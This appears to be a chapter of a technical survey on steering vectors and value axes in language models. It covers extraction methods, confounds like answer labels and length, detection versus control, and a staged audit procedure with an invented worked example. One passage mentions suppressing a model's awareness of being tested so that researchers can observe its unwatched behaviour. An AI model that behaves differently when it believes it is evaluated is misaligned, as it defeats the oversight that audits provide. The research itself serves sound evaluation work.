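Steering vectors are computed by the same subtraction as word axes, and most of the problems with word axes have a counterpart in steering. Some are milder, because a researcher can put the same question on both sides of a contrastive pair, whereas "rich" and "poor" inevitably differ in more than wealth. Researchers can also test a steering vector by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output, which they can't do with a word axis. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

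### The choice of examples

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine how a vector's effect varies from one question to the next. They applied the answer-letter method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's character and behaviour. They defined the model's propensity on each question as its raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They then steered at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a line through each question's propensities. The slope of the line is the steerability, and a negative slope means that adding the vector made the behaviour less likely. In several datasets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope, which would not be visible in an average.

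Datasets' steerability in Llama 2 7B correlated at 0.77 with their steerability in Qwen 1.5 14B, although the two models differ in size, design and training data. Success therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and the examples than on the model, so an auditor would learn little by comparing the steerability of two models. The vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, but less well, and they carried over best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem because steering is meant to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

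Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the examples more systematically. For each of 36 of these datasets, they built seven vectors in Llama 2 7B, one per prompt type. The prompt types differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. However, they moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction, compared with about half for a vector with no systematic effect. These percentages include changes too small to flip an answer.

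The vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, even though they came from the same questions. The choice of prompt mattered little for steering on average, but it could matter a great deal for measurement, because two directions with a cosine of 0.07 are almost at right angles and can rank the same texts quite differently. *Bad Seeds* found the same problem with published lists of female words. Braun's longer study, posted in February 2026, reports that many prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8, but that the correlations across individual questions were mixed and sometimes negative.

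### Why agreement among the differences matters

Braun and colleagues found that a behaviour is easier to steer when the activation differences for its contrastive pairs point in similar directions. Their average is then close to the change that each example needs. Differences that point in dissimilar directions partly cancel, and their average may point away from the change that a particular example needs.

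Braun's extension measures the cancellation by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of their average:

M = mean |dᵢ| / |d̄|.

M is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it grows as they cancel. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, the average cosine between a difference and the steering vector is 1/M. An M of 2 then means a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees, close to the 57 degrees that Grand and colleagues found for seed words about size. The contrast the pairs share makes up 1/M² of the total squared length, or 25% when M is 2 and 6% when M is 4. Five hundred random directions would give an M of about 22, so the pairs in even the least steerable datasets share something, though not necessarily the behaviour.

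Part of the link between agreement and success arises because the researchers added the average without rescaling it, so cancellation also shortened the vector and weakened its effect. That can explain smaller effects but not why more questions moved the wrong way, since shortening a vector does not reverse it. Braun also acknowledges that the link is a correlation. Agreement and steerability may both result from the model having a coherent direction for the behaviour.

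Agreement between vectors can also be misleading. When the prompts contained instructions but no answers, vectors built from only ten pairs were nearly identical to vectors built from all the pairs, with a cosine above 0.95 for most datasets. With the original prompts, which contained answers but no instructions, reaching that similarity took about 150 pairs. But the instruction vectors did not steer more reliably. They probably agreed because every pair contained the same two instructions, so the contrast between the instructions appeared in every difference. Seed pairs for a word axis are misleadingly consistent in the same way when they share a flaw.

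Braun also found that steering tends to work better when the activations for the two kinds of answer separate more clearly along the steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality. The results may be compatible, because the two studies measured both things differently. Braun divided the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of answer by the spread around those averages, and measured how much steering changed the answers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* used the size of the difference between the averages and the trait score after steering, which also depends on how strongly the model showed the trait before.

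Braun also trained linear classifiers, which separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly even in the least steerable datasets. This doesn't establish that the model had a clear direction for the behaviour that the average missed, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and each activation had 4,096 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, just as Erk and Apidianaki could fit shuffled word ratings perfectly.

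Some behaviours may need more than one direction, as morality might. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in direction to a concept taking different forms in different contexts. Weighting the prompts differently gave nearly the same vector, with a cosine above 0.99, and hardly any improvement. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes another possibility, that a model encodes a concept nonlinearly, so a difference in means fails even though the information is present.

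### How to extract a direction

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared ways of turning the same contrastive pairs into a vector. They proved that the difference in means is the best choice for one specific goal, which is to bring each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner by adding the same vector v to all of them. The proof follows from splitting the average squared error into two parts:

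(1/n) Σ|dᵢ − v|² = (1/n) Σ|dᵢ − d̄|² + |d̄ − v|².

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v equals the average difference d̄.

PCA can miss this direction completely. Standard PCA subtracts the average difference before finding the direction of greatest variation, which removes the contrast the researcher wants. In the invented example, the differences for rich–poor and affluent–destitute are (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, −0.8), and their average is (0.6, −0.6). Subtracting the average leaves (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2). The first component is then (0.71, 0.71), which is at right angles to the affluence axis, and "opera" and "boxing" both score 0.88 on it. Bolukbasi's version avoids this because it does not subtract the average difference.

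The same thing happens with real activations. Im and Li found that positive and negative examples of corrigibility differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA vector. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* applied a similar method to the averages for each question. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the ordinary steering vector and steered much worse.

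These are some of Im and Li's results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The multiple-choice rows give the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The written-reply rows give the difference in GPT-4's 1-to-10 rating between adding and subtracting the vector.

| Behaviour and test | Difference in means | PCA of differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, multiple choice | 86% | 64% | 79% |
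| Refusal, multiple choice | 88% | 64% | 79% |
| Wealth-seeking, multiple choice | 64% | 54% | 56% |
| Corrigibility, written replies | 2.3 | −0.2 | 7.6 |
| Refusal, written replies | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wealth-seeking, written replies | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The difference in means did best on all seven behaviours in the multiple-choice test, but the classifier beat it on three of the seven in written replies. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length. The PCA vectors had length one and the researchers multiplied them by at most 3, so some may have failed because they were too short. The theorem doesn't settle which method works best, because bringing activations closer together is different from changing what a model writes or finding the direction that represents a concept.

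### Answer labels, length and topic

Answer labels can distort a steering vector much as word frequency distorts a word axis. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B marked the answer showing the behaviour, so that the letters would cancel out of the vector. Even with this balancing, steering worked better towards one letter than the other. It favoured B for corrigibility and A for self-awareness, and generally favoured "Yes" over "No".

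In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradictory items, the correct answer was always "contradiction" and wrong answers were nearly always "entailment". A vector built from correct and wrong answers therefore captured a preference for one label, and could change the score without improving the reasoning. Vectors built with PCA had the same problem. A value questionnaire would have it too if agreeing always expressed the value. One remedy is to balance correct and wrong answers within each type of item.

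Vectors built from written replies can pick up the length and style of those replies. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) compared replies that models wrote under different style instructions. Replies written under the instruction to be engaging were longer in 74.6% of comparisons, against 20.9% for the instruction to be efficient. Longer replies also tended to get higher ratings for friendliness and empathy. The study tested prompts, not vectors, but it strengthens the suspicion that some persona vectors partly measure length. Style and length don't always change together, since the instruction to be impartial raised ratings for impartiality without making replies longer.

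Vocabulary is another confound. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests how well various methods detect 500 concepts in text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A difference in means scored 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so most of the success did not require the model's activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma models under test wrote most of the negative ones, so differences between the models' writing may also have raised the scores.

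### A neutral pole

Many steering studies contrast a behaviour with its absence instead of its opposite. Grand and colleagues found that word axes did much worse with only one pole, and other researchers have questioned whether the two poles of an axis for race are opposites. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) shows that a neutral pole can work very badly for values.

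Xu and Sun built one vector for each of two rival ethical theories. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the principle behind it, while in act utilitarianism it depends on how much the act adds to overall well-being. For each of 64 moral dilemmas, the study recorded a model's activation after an instruction to apply one of the theories and after a neutral instruction that asked only for a decision and its reasons. The difference between the two activations, averaged over the dilemmas, gave the vector for that theory. The study built vectors this way in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B, and also tried two other extraction methods.

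A language model then scored every reply to eight new dilemmas from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory. Prompting a model with one theory raised the score for that theory and lowered the score for the other, with a gap of 0.75 to 1 point between the two changes. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors, however, differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score, and they often produced identical replies. Two further sets of dilemmas, 24 in all, gave the same result for the main method. A vector could easily have outperformed a random one in this experiment and still have been mislabeled.

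Xu and Sun write the Kantian vector as s + d and the utilitarian vector as s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that distinguishes them. The distinguishing part made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the effect of an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory, so both vectors mostly represented applying some ethical theory.

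Subtracting one vector from the other removes s and the neutral pole with it. At the same length as the original vectors, the resulting axis still recovered only about a tenth of the selectivity of prompting. But a neutral pole does not always fail. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, shared much less, and each moved the tone in its own direction.

The result matters for value vectors because researchers often build them from answers that express a value and answers that don't. A benevolence vector built this way might mostly represent the expression of any value. Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 value vectors, which removes this common part from the geometry, along with any general positive tone. Both could remain in studies that skip this step. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a different safeguard. It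 accepts a set of test prompts only if steering a behaviour changes that behaviour at least 1.5 times as much as any other.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The Kantian and utilitarian vectors have different names but nearly the same direction. Vectors with very different directions can also have the same effect on a behaviour. For a small change, adding v changes a behaviour score by approximately g · v, where g is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If g is (1, 0), the vectors (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, −0.8) both raise the score by 0.5, although the cosine between them is −0.44. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the effect on a single score determines only the component of v along g, so v can vary freely in the other 4,095 dimensions.

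Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that infinitely many vectors produce exactly the same output. Their proof uses the same kind of approximation. If a direction v₀ has no effect on the later layers, then v and v + v₀ have identical effects. The proof is correct under that condition, but the condition is hard to check. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from how activations varied over 200 prompts, but 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions around their average, even if the model responds to others.

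Their claim is also stronger than their experiments support. In one experiment, they steered two models toward five traits, using either a difference in means or a PCA vector. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet both led to similar trait scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, and the comparison can't rule this out because it did not include the unsteered model.

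In another experiment, they added a random perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector and measured how far the model's raw scores for the next token moved. In Qwen, the random vector moved the scores about as much as steering had, so the model was clearly not ignoring it. The researchers emphasise that this shift was only 0.67 to 0.73 times as large as the shift from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, if the model responded equally to every direction, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length is a change √2 times as large as adding one. The Qwen result is therefore no evidence that the model ignores some directions. The ratios for Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, and give that claim some support.

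The seven prompt types that Braun and colleagues tested are better evidence that steering vectors are not unique. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, yet they clearly changed the answers on the most steerable datasets, with similar average effects. Abootorabi and colleagues' optimised value vectors, which could steer without forming a circle, are another example. Any vector that works is enough for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour, but an auditor who wants to take readings has to choose one and can't tell from steering success which is right.

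### Detection and control come apart

The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best controls it. Wu and colleagues tested both detection and steering on Gemma 2 models. The detection score is the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines ratings for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency, and is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

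| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The first three methods were equally good at detection, but their steering scores differed more than fivefold. Picking sparse autoencoder features for their ability to detect a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple baselines. Even if they can, the other methods' detection scores would still not predict how well they steer.

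Steering with a vector that detects a concept can even suppress that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, built vectors for individual attention heads, the parallel units within a layer's attention mechanism, in three models and for five concepts. Some vectors separated texts with and without the concept very well, but adding them consistently made the concept less common in the output. The effect of these vectors was reversed on average, whereas in Tan and colleagues' study steering usually went wrong for a minority of the questions.

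Adding such a vector raises the reading at the head where it is added, as a matter of arithmetic. But the researchers found that readings fell at later heads that detect the same concept, as if the concept were absent. They used these later readings to decide when to reverse a vector's sign, which improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. This improvement supports their account, although they studied single heads and not the residual stream, where most value vectors come from. A high reading at the head where the vector is added could mislead an auditor who assumes that more of the direction means more of the behaviour.

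### What an intervention adds

Word vectors produce no output, so researchers could only test whether anything depended on an axis by building another program that used it. Steering tests this directly in the language model, which is an advance over correlating an axis with human ratings. If adding a vector changes the model's answers more than adding random vectors of the same length does, its later layers respond to that direction.

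The experiment does not show what the direction represents, because adding a vector can increase a trait that the vector does not measure. Xu and Sun call such steering "fat-handed", a term from the philosophy of causation for an intervention that changes the named variable along with others that also affect the outcome. If a benevolence vector also encodes warmth and length, adding it increases all three, and a judge who scores only benevolence will attribute the effect to benevolence alone.

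Another finding by Im and Li is hard to reconcile with the idea that a vector simply represents a behaviour. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the answer showing the behaviour, adding the difference in means lowered that answer's probability by 44 percentage points for corrigibility, 34 for refusal and 53 for the survival instinct. The classifier's vectors raised it on the same questions, which suggests that the drop is not just the effect any disturbance would have on a high probability. But these vectors were also shorter, so they may have disturbed the model less. Im and Li's explanation is that the difference in means points from the negative examples to the positive ones, so it need not work from any other starting point.

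Successful steering also doesn't show that the unsteered model holds the value. Tan and colleagues distinguish propensity, which is how strongly a model favours a behaviour, from steerability, which is how much the propensity changes when the researcher adds the vector. Suppose one model has a propensity of −2 for the benevolent answer, another has +2, and steering at strength 1 adds 1.5 to both. The models are equally steerable, but the first still prefers the other answer, and the second preferred the benevolent one before steering. Subtracting a vector often produces the opposite behaviour, so if steerability proved that a model was benevolent, it would also prove that the model was malevolent. The propensity without steering is better evidence about disposition, but measuring it doesn't require a vector.

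An auditor who combines readings with steering tests can still be misled, because the reading and the effect may come from different parts of the same vector. The auditor would use readings to show how much of the direction is present in the unsteered model, and steering to show that the direction affects behaviour. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for the topic of the text and one for the tendency to help, and only the second affects what the model does. Let the value vector be (0.8, 0.6). Adding it raises the tendency to help by 0.6, so it passes the steering test. But if the two entries vary independently and the topic entry has four times the standard deviation of the other, almost all the variation in the readings comes from the topic, and the readings have a correlation of only 0.18 with the tendency to help.

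The problem matters in practice when an audit uses steering. Xu and Sun give the example of a study by Hua and colleagues, who used a vector to suppress a model's awareness of being tested so that they could see how it would behave in normal use. If that vector also reduced a related trait, such as general caution, the behaviour they observed would partly reflect that change rather than the model people use.

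## What checks would an audit by axes need?

An audit needs several tests, because neither a stable reading nor successful steering is enough to validate a value axis. Social scientists organise such tests through measurement modelling. They write down how a hidden quantity is supposed to produce the observed numbers, then test each assumption separately.

### Measurement modelling

Jacobs and Wallach start with the simple case of height. Each measurement is the true height plus an error:

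ĥₙ = h + εₙ.

Averaging many measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For example, men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more than women. Benevolence is harder to measure than height because the researcher must also assume which observable things it affects.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. Besides discriminant validity, they ask whether the results look plausible (face validity) and whether the procedure covers the whole construct and nothing else (content validity). They also ask whether the procedure agrees with established measures of the same thing (convergent validity), predicts related facts not used to build it (predictive validity), and supports interesting hypotheses about the construct (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens when people start using the procedure.

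*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) turned most of this list into tests for measures of bias in text and language models. It defines bias as the distance between the associations a researcher finds and a reference that the researcher must state. Suppose an occupation has an association of 0.3 with women and 0.5 with men (invented numbers). Dividing each by the total gives 0.375 and 0.625. The bias is |0.375 − 0.5| + |0.625 − 0.5| = 0.25 if the reference is an equal split, but zero if it is a workforce that is 37.5% female. A value reading also needs a reference, because an auditor can't tell whether 0.18 is high or low without comparing it with an earlier model, human answers or the developer's stated aims.

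Across 104 occupations, Bommasani and Liang's measures for word embeddings correlated significantly with American employment statistics, while older measures that use PCA often did not. Another older measure had a strong negative correlation. It added a word's cosines with "man" and "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other, so it could not measure a difference. These results are useful, but word embeddings have always done best on gender and occupation. The tests also don't check discriminant validity, which matters most when an axis has to distinguish one value from similar values.

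Their results also show why the consequences of using a measure matter. Eight attempts to remove bias from word vectors all lowered the score their designers had targeted, but seven raised bias according to Bommasani and Liang's measure. A developer could likewise train a model to score higher on a published benevolence axis without making it more benevolent.

### Seven checks in order

These ideas suggest seven checks for a value axis. The early ones take little effort, and if an axis fails one of them, the later ones are usually pointless.

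1. **Define the target.** Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate the many things people mean by a concept from the explicit definition that a researcher adopts. An auditor might define benevolence as how often a model's advice puts the welfare of the user's family and friends ahead of the user's own success when the two conflict. The definition should also state which conversations it covers and whether the claim concerns the training text, the model's representation or its disposition. People without technical training can argue about a definition like this before anyone builds an axis.
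2. **Vary the contrast sets.** Published seed lists and prompt types for the same concept have produced very different directions, so the auditor needs sets by different writers, on different topics and in different formats. Twenty paraphrases of one template count as little more than one set.
3. **Compare with random directions.** Training changes activations in many directions at once, so some movement along any axis is to be expected.
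4. **Control surface features.** These include length, vocabulary, tone and answer labels. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, the average effect of steering fell to about zero when the researchers reversed the labels.
5. **Separate related values.** The auditor should read the same texts on axes for power, conformity and general approval, and see how much of the result remains after removing those readings. Distinct concepts can have nearly the same vector, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found for the two in its title. With a two-ended axis, the auditor should also score each pole separately, because a rise could mean more achievement or less benevolence.
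6. **Predict behaviour on unseen tasks.** The auditor fixes the axis and the prediction in advance, then tests them on a different kind of task. The axis should also predict better than something simpler, such as word counts.
7. **Intervene.** The auditor moves activations along the same direction that produced the readings and asks judges who don't know the direction of the change to compare the outputs. In *Don't Ask* (2026), an outside model judged pairs of replies steered in opposite directions, with a median accuracy of 0.82 where guessing gives 0.5.

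A claim about training text doesn't need the last two checks. A claim about disposition needs the sixth, and a claim that the direction affects behaviour needs the seventh. A weak result on the seventh check doesn't make the readings wrong. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The direction that best separated true from false answers changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference-in-means direction did.

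### Which random directions?

The third check is easy to pass if the auditor draws random directions from all possible directions. Suppose a text's activations before and after fine-tuning have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Scaled to length one, they are 0.28 apart. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random directions would then show a shift of less than about 0.009. An axis for almost any real property of text, including its length, could easily show a larger shift.

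*SteerCheck* (2026) adds two stricter comparisons. One uses random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. The other keeps the contrastive pairs but randomly decides, for each pair, which text counts as positive before averaging. This is meant to remove only the meaning of the labels, but some of it remains because the random choices seldom balance exactly. If the pairs have an M of 2, like those in Braun's most steerable datasets, the shuffled axis will typically have a cosine of about ±0.4 with the real one. Outperforming shuffled axes is therefore stronger evidence for the real axis than failing to outperform them is against it.

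A steering test needs control directions that disturb the model as much as the steering vector does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) matched its controls to the steering vector by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, while all the controls stayed near zero. But each comparison used only 20 controls, and an unremarkable direction would beat all 20 about once in 21 attempts. Using a single control is much worse, because a random direction can itself change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the outcome under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested.

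### Comparing two models

Two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions. Even when they have the same number, the first entry in one model has no particular connection to the first entry in the other. The scales differ too. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Cosines remove differences in length, but one model's activations may still be more similar to one another overall than the other model's are.

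Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps on ordinary text to translate activations from model B into model A's space, where A's axis can score them. They tested this on the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews. A's axes achieved 81–91% of the above-chance performance of B's own axes, while transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. The axis result is impressive, given that the maps were fitted without labels for truth or sentiment. But the performance score depends only on the order of the readings. Adding 0.1 to every reading in B would not change the score, so a good score doesn't show that a reading of 0.18 means the same in both models.

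The choice of layer is another difficulty. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked 17 concepts through the layers of 29 models. A concept's direction changed substantially between the layer where it began to form and the layer where it was complete, with an average cosine of 0.285 between the two directions. An audit that reads layer 20 in two models may therefore be comparing different stages of processing.

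Social scientists call the missing property measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in each group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats it as necessary for comparing models' scores with people's. Some researchers find strict invariance too demanding. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, even the human survey index it uses lacks invariance across countries, and the index's creator rejects the strict requirement.

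A more modest safeguard is a noise floor, the difference a procedure produces when nothing relevant has changed. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias scores across languages, uses one. An auditor could estimate a noise floor by fine-tuning a copy of the model on an equal amount of unrelated text.

Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning is easier, because the two spaces usually stay close. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activations kept a cosine above 0.96 with their original values. But the features a sparse autoencoder extracted from those activations changed much more, with cosines as low as 0.557. Even at a cosine of 0.96, a reading can change by up to 0.28, far more than many of the shifts an auditor might want to interpret.

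The auditor can hold the old axis fixed or rebuild it from the same contrast sets in the new model. If v is the axis and h the activation, both of length one, the change in a rebuilt reading has two parts:

v_new · h_new − v_old · h_old = v_old · (h_new − h_old) + (v_new − v_old) · h_new.

The first part is the change on the fixed axis, and the second comes from the change in the axis itself. Either can mislead. For example, if the old axis is (1, 0) and a text has the activation (0.6, 0.8), the text reads 0.6. Training then swaps the two entries for every text, and the later layers adapt so that the model behaves exactly as before. The fixed axis now falsely shows a rise to 0.8, while the rebuilt axis, (0, 1), still gives 0.6. But if the contrast texts on achievement become more strongly associated with wealth during training, the rebuilt axis will include some wealth, and the reading for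 a text about money can change even if its activation doesn't. If the fixed and rebuilt axes disagree, the auditor can't attribute the difference to the model's values.

The result also depends on which texts the audit uses. Running the same texts through both models tests for a change in representation, while using each model's own answers also picks up changes in what it writes. Running both sets of answers through one unchanged model avoids comparing two embedding spaces, but it measures only the answers, as when Schramowski and colleagues scored GPT-2's sentences with BERT.

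### A worked audit

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant to give career advice, and an auditor wants to know whether the assistant now favours achievement over benevolence. The auditor measures the assistant's answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning, with higher readings closer to achievement. A fixed axis and a rebuilt one give the same result. All the numbers are invented.

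| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average reading before fine-tuning | 0.12 |
| Average reading after fine-tuning | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation of the shift across 20 contrast sets | 0.05 |
| Size of shift that 95% of random directions stay below | 0.04 |
| Average shift with answer length matched | 0.02 |

With only the first two numbers, the auditor may conclude that the average reading rose by 0.06, but the rise could be an accident of the contrast texts.

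The 20 contrast sets make it unlikely that the average rise is an accident of which sets were chosen. The shifts have a standard deviation of 0.05, so if the sets are independent, the standard error of the average shift is 0.05/√20, or about 0.011. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.08. The auditor can conclude that the rise would probably appear with other sets of the same kind. One set would not have been enough, because about one set in nine would show a fall if the shifts follow a bell curve.

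Fine-tuning moved the answers by 0.06 along this axis and by less than 0.04 along 95% of the random directions. An auditor who stopped here could report a statistically significant move towards achievement that is stable across contrast sets and larger than expected by chance.

But the fine-tuned assistant also writes longer answers. When the auditor pairs old and new answers of similar length and repeats the measurement, the shift falls by two thirds, to 0.02. The remaining shift is within the range of the random directions, and if the contrast sets vary as much as before, its confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.04. The measurements therefore no longer support the claim that the assistant has moved towards achievement.

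The earlier checks could not have detected this problem. If the achievement texts were longer than the benevolence texts in most of the contrast sets, those sets would give axes that partly measure length. The result would be stable across those sets, and it would beat random directions because the old and new answers do differ in length.

The auditor can't conclude that the assistant's values stayed the same, because a stronger concern with achievement might lead to longer answers, for example by adding plans and targets. Matching on length would then remove part of the real effect. The next step would be to rebuild the axis from texts of equal length and ask both versions for answers of a fixed length. The auditor has little reason to go on to related values, prediction or intervention unless a shift still appears in that test.

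### Questionnaires as an outside criterion

The sixth check requires a valid measure of behaviour. Questionnaires are the easiest to run and can cover many values quickly, but a model may respond to the form of a question rather than its content.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a personality questionnaire. Some of its items point towards a trait ("I worry about things") and others away from it ("I keep my cool"). If F and R are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, and m is the middle of the scale, then

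trait = m + (F − R)/2 and bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1. If the questionnaire had only the first kind of item, both would score 4 for anxiety.

Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. It was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear. The share for models would be high even with a modest bias if the models barely differed in personality, but most of the apparent differences between them were still not differences in the traits. A battery of risk tests gave similar results, including for tasks in which the model chose between options. One remedy is to balance the items so that agreeing, or choosing option A, doesn't always point to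 the same trait.

Perhaps the problem is that these questionnaires were designed for people. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five highly consistent scales, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, but the scales had almost no validity as measures of behavior. When 151 people rated samples of the models' replies, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. The ratings were noisy, but reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. With only 25 models, the result for any one scale is uncertain, though the average is low enough to rule out a strong link.

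Contreras also found a problem with using language models as judges, as most steering studies do. On a scale for responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at 0.18 with ratings by people. A value axis could therefore correlate with both a model's questionnaire answers and an AI judge's ratings without matching what people see in the replies.

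### Behavioural tests and their limits

Choices between conflicting options are closer to what an auditor wants to predict. *Knowing But Not Doing* gave ten models and 47 people Schwartz's questionnaire and then asked them to choose between actions in situations taken from Reddit. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices reflected was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Rewording the prompt changed the models' questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average and their choices by 2.5%, so the choices were more reliable.

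They may also be less informative. The ten models' average choices were almost identical, correlating at 0.99 to 1.00 with each other and at 0.99 with the average human choices. The models may really have the same priorities, but some of the options, which GPT-4o and Qwen wrote, may simply have been better advice. A test on which every model gets the same result can't validate an axis that is supposed to distinguish between models. Similarly, word axes had low correlations with a survey whose results varied little.

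*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of methods. It used 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations, and had each model rate possible responses separately, choose between them, and write its own answer. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. The median configuration chose the option it had rated higher about 73% of the time. Each method also produced an ordering of Schwartz's ten values. The median correlation between orderings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The correlation between Schwartz's questionnaire and free answers was just 0.04.

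Both kinds of behavioural test had weaknesses. The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations that met the criteria for this test, so an auditor has to present every pair in both orders. For free answers, the results depended on which program identified the values. One program found no value in almost half of the answers, while the others found at least one in about 97%.

Chetvergov and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the models' activations and tested them on other collections of situations. Classifiers for ratings and free answers still worked, but for choices under conflict, the median result was worse than a baseline with shuffled labels. This matters for the sixth check because an axis that predicts choices in one set of dilemmas may fail in the next.

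A model can also represent something that doesn't appear in its output. Bommasani and Liang found more gender bias in GPT-2's activations than in its training data, but slightly less in the text it generated. They used a classifier for the activations and word counts for the text, so the difference in methods may explain part of the gap. They point out that bias absent from generated text could still affect a model after further training. A failed prediction may therefore mean the axis is wrong, or that the test didn't elicit the behaviour.

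Economists who ask people what they would pay for something, such as a cleaner lake, can sometimes compare the answers with real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that this check has no direct counterpart for language models, which have nothing at stake, and that whether they behave differently when they believe the stakes are real is an open question. Economists also use a scope test, which checks that people value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. This test also works for language models because it needs no true answer for comparison. An auditor could test a benevolence axis by checking that helping a neighbour and her children scores at least as high as helping the neighbour alone, with the two descriptions matched for length.
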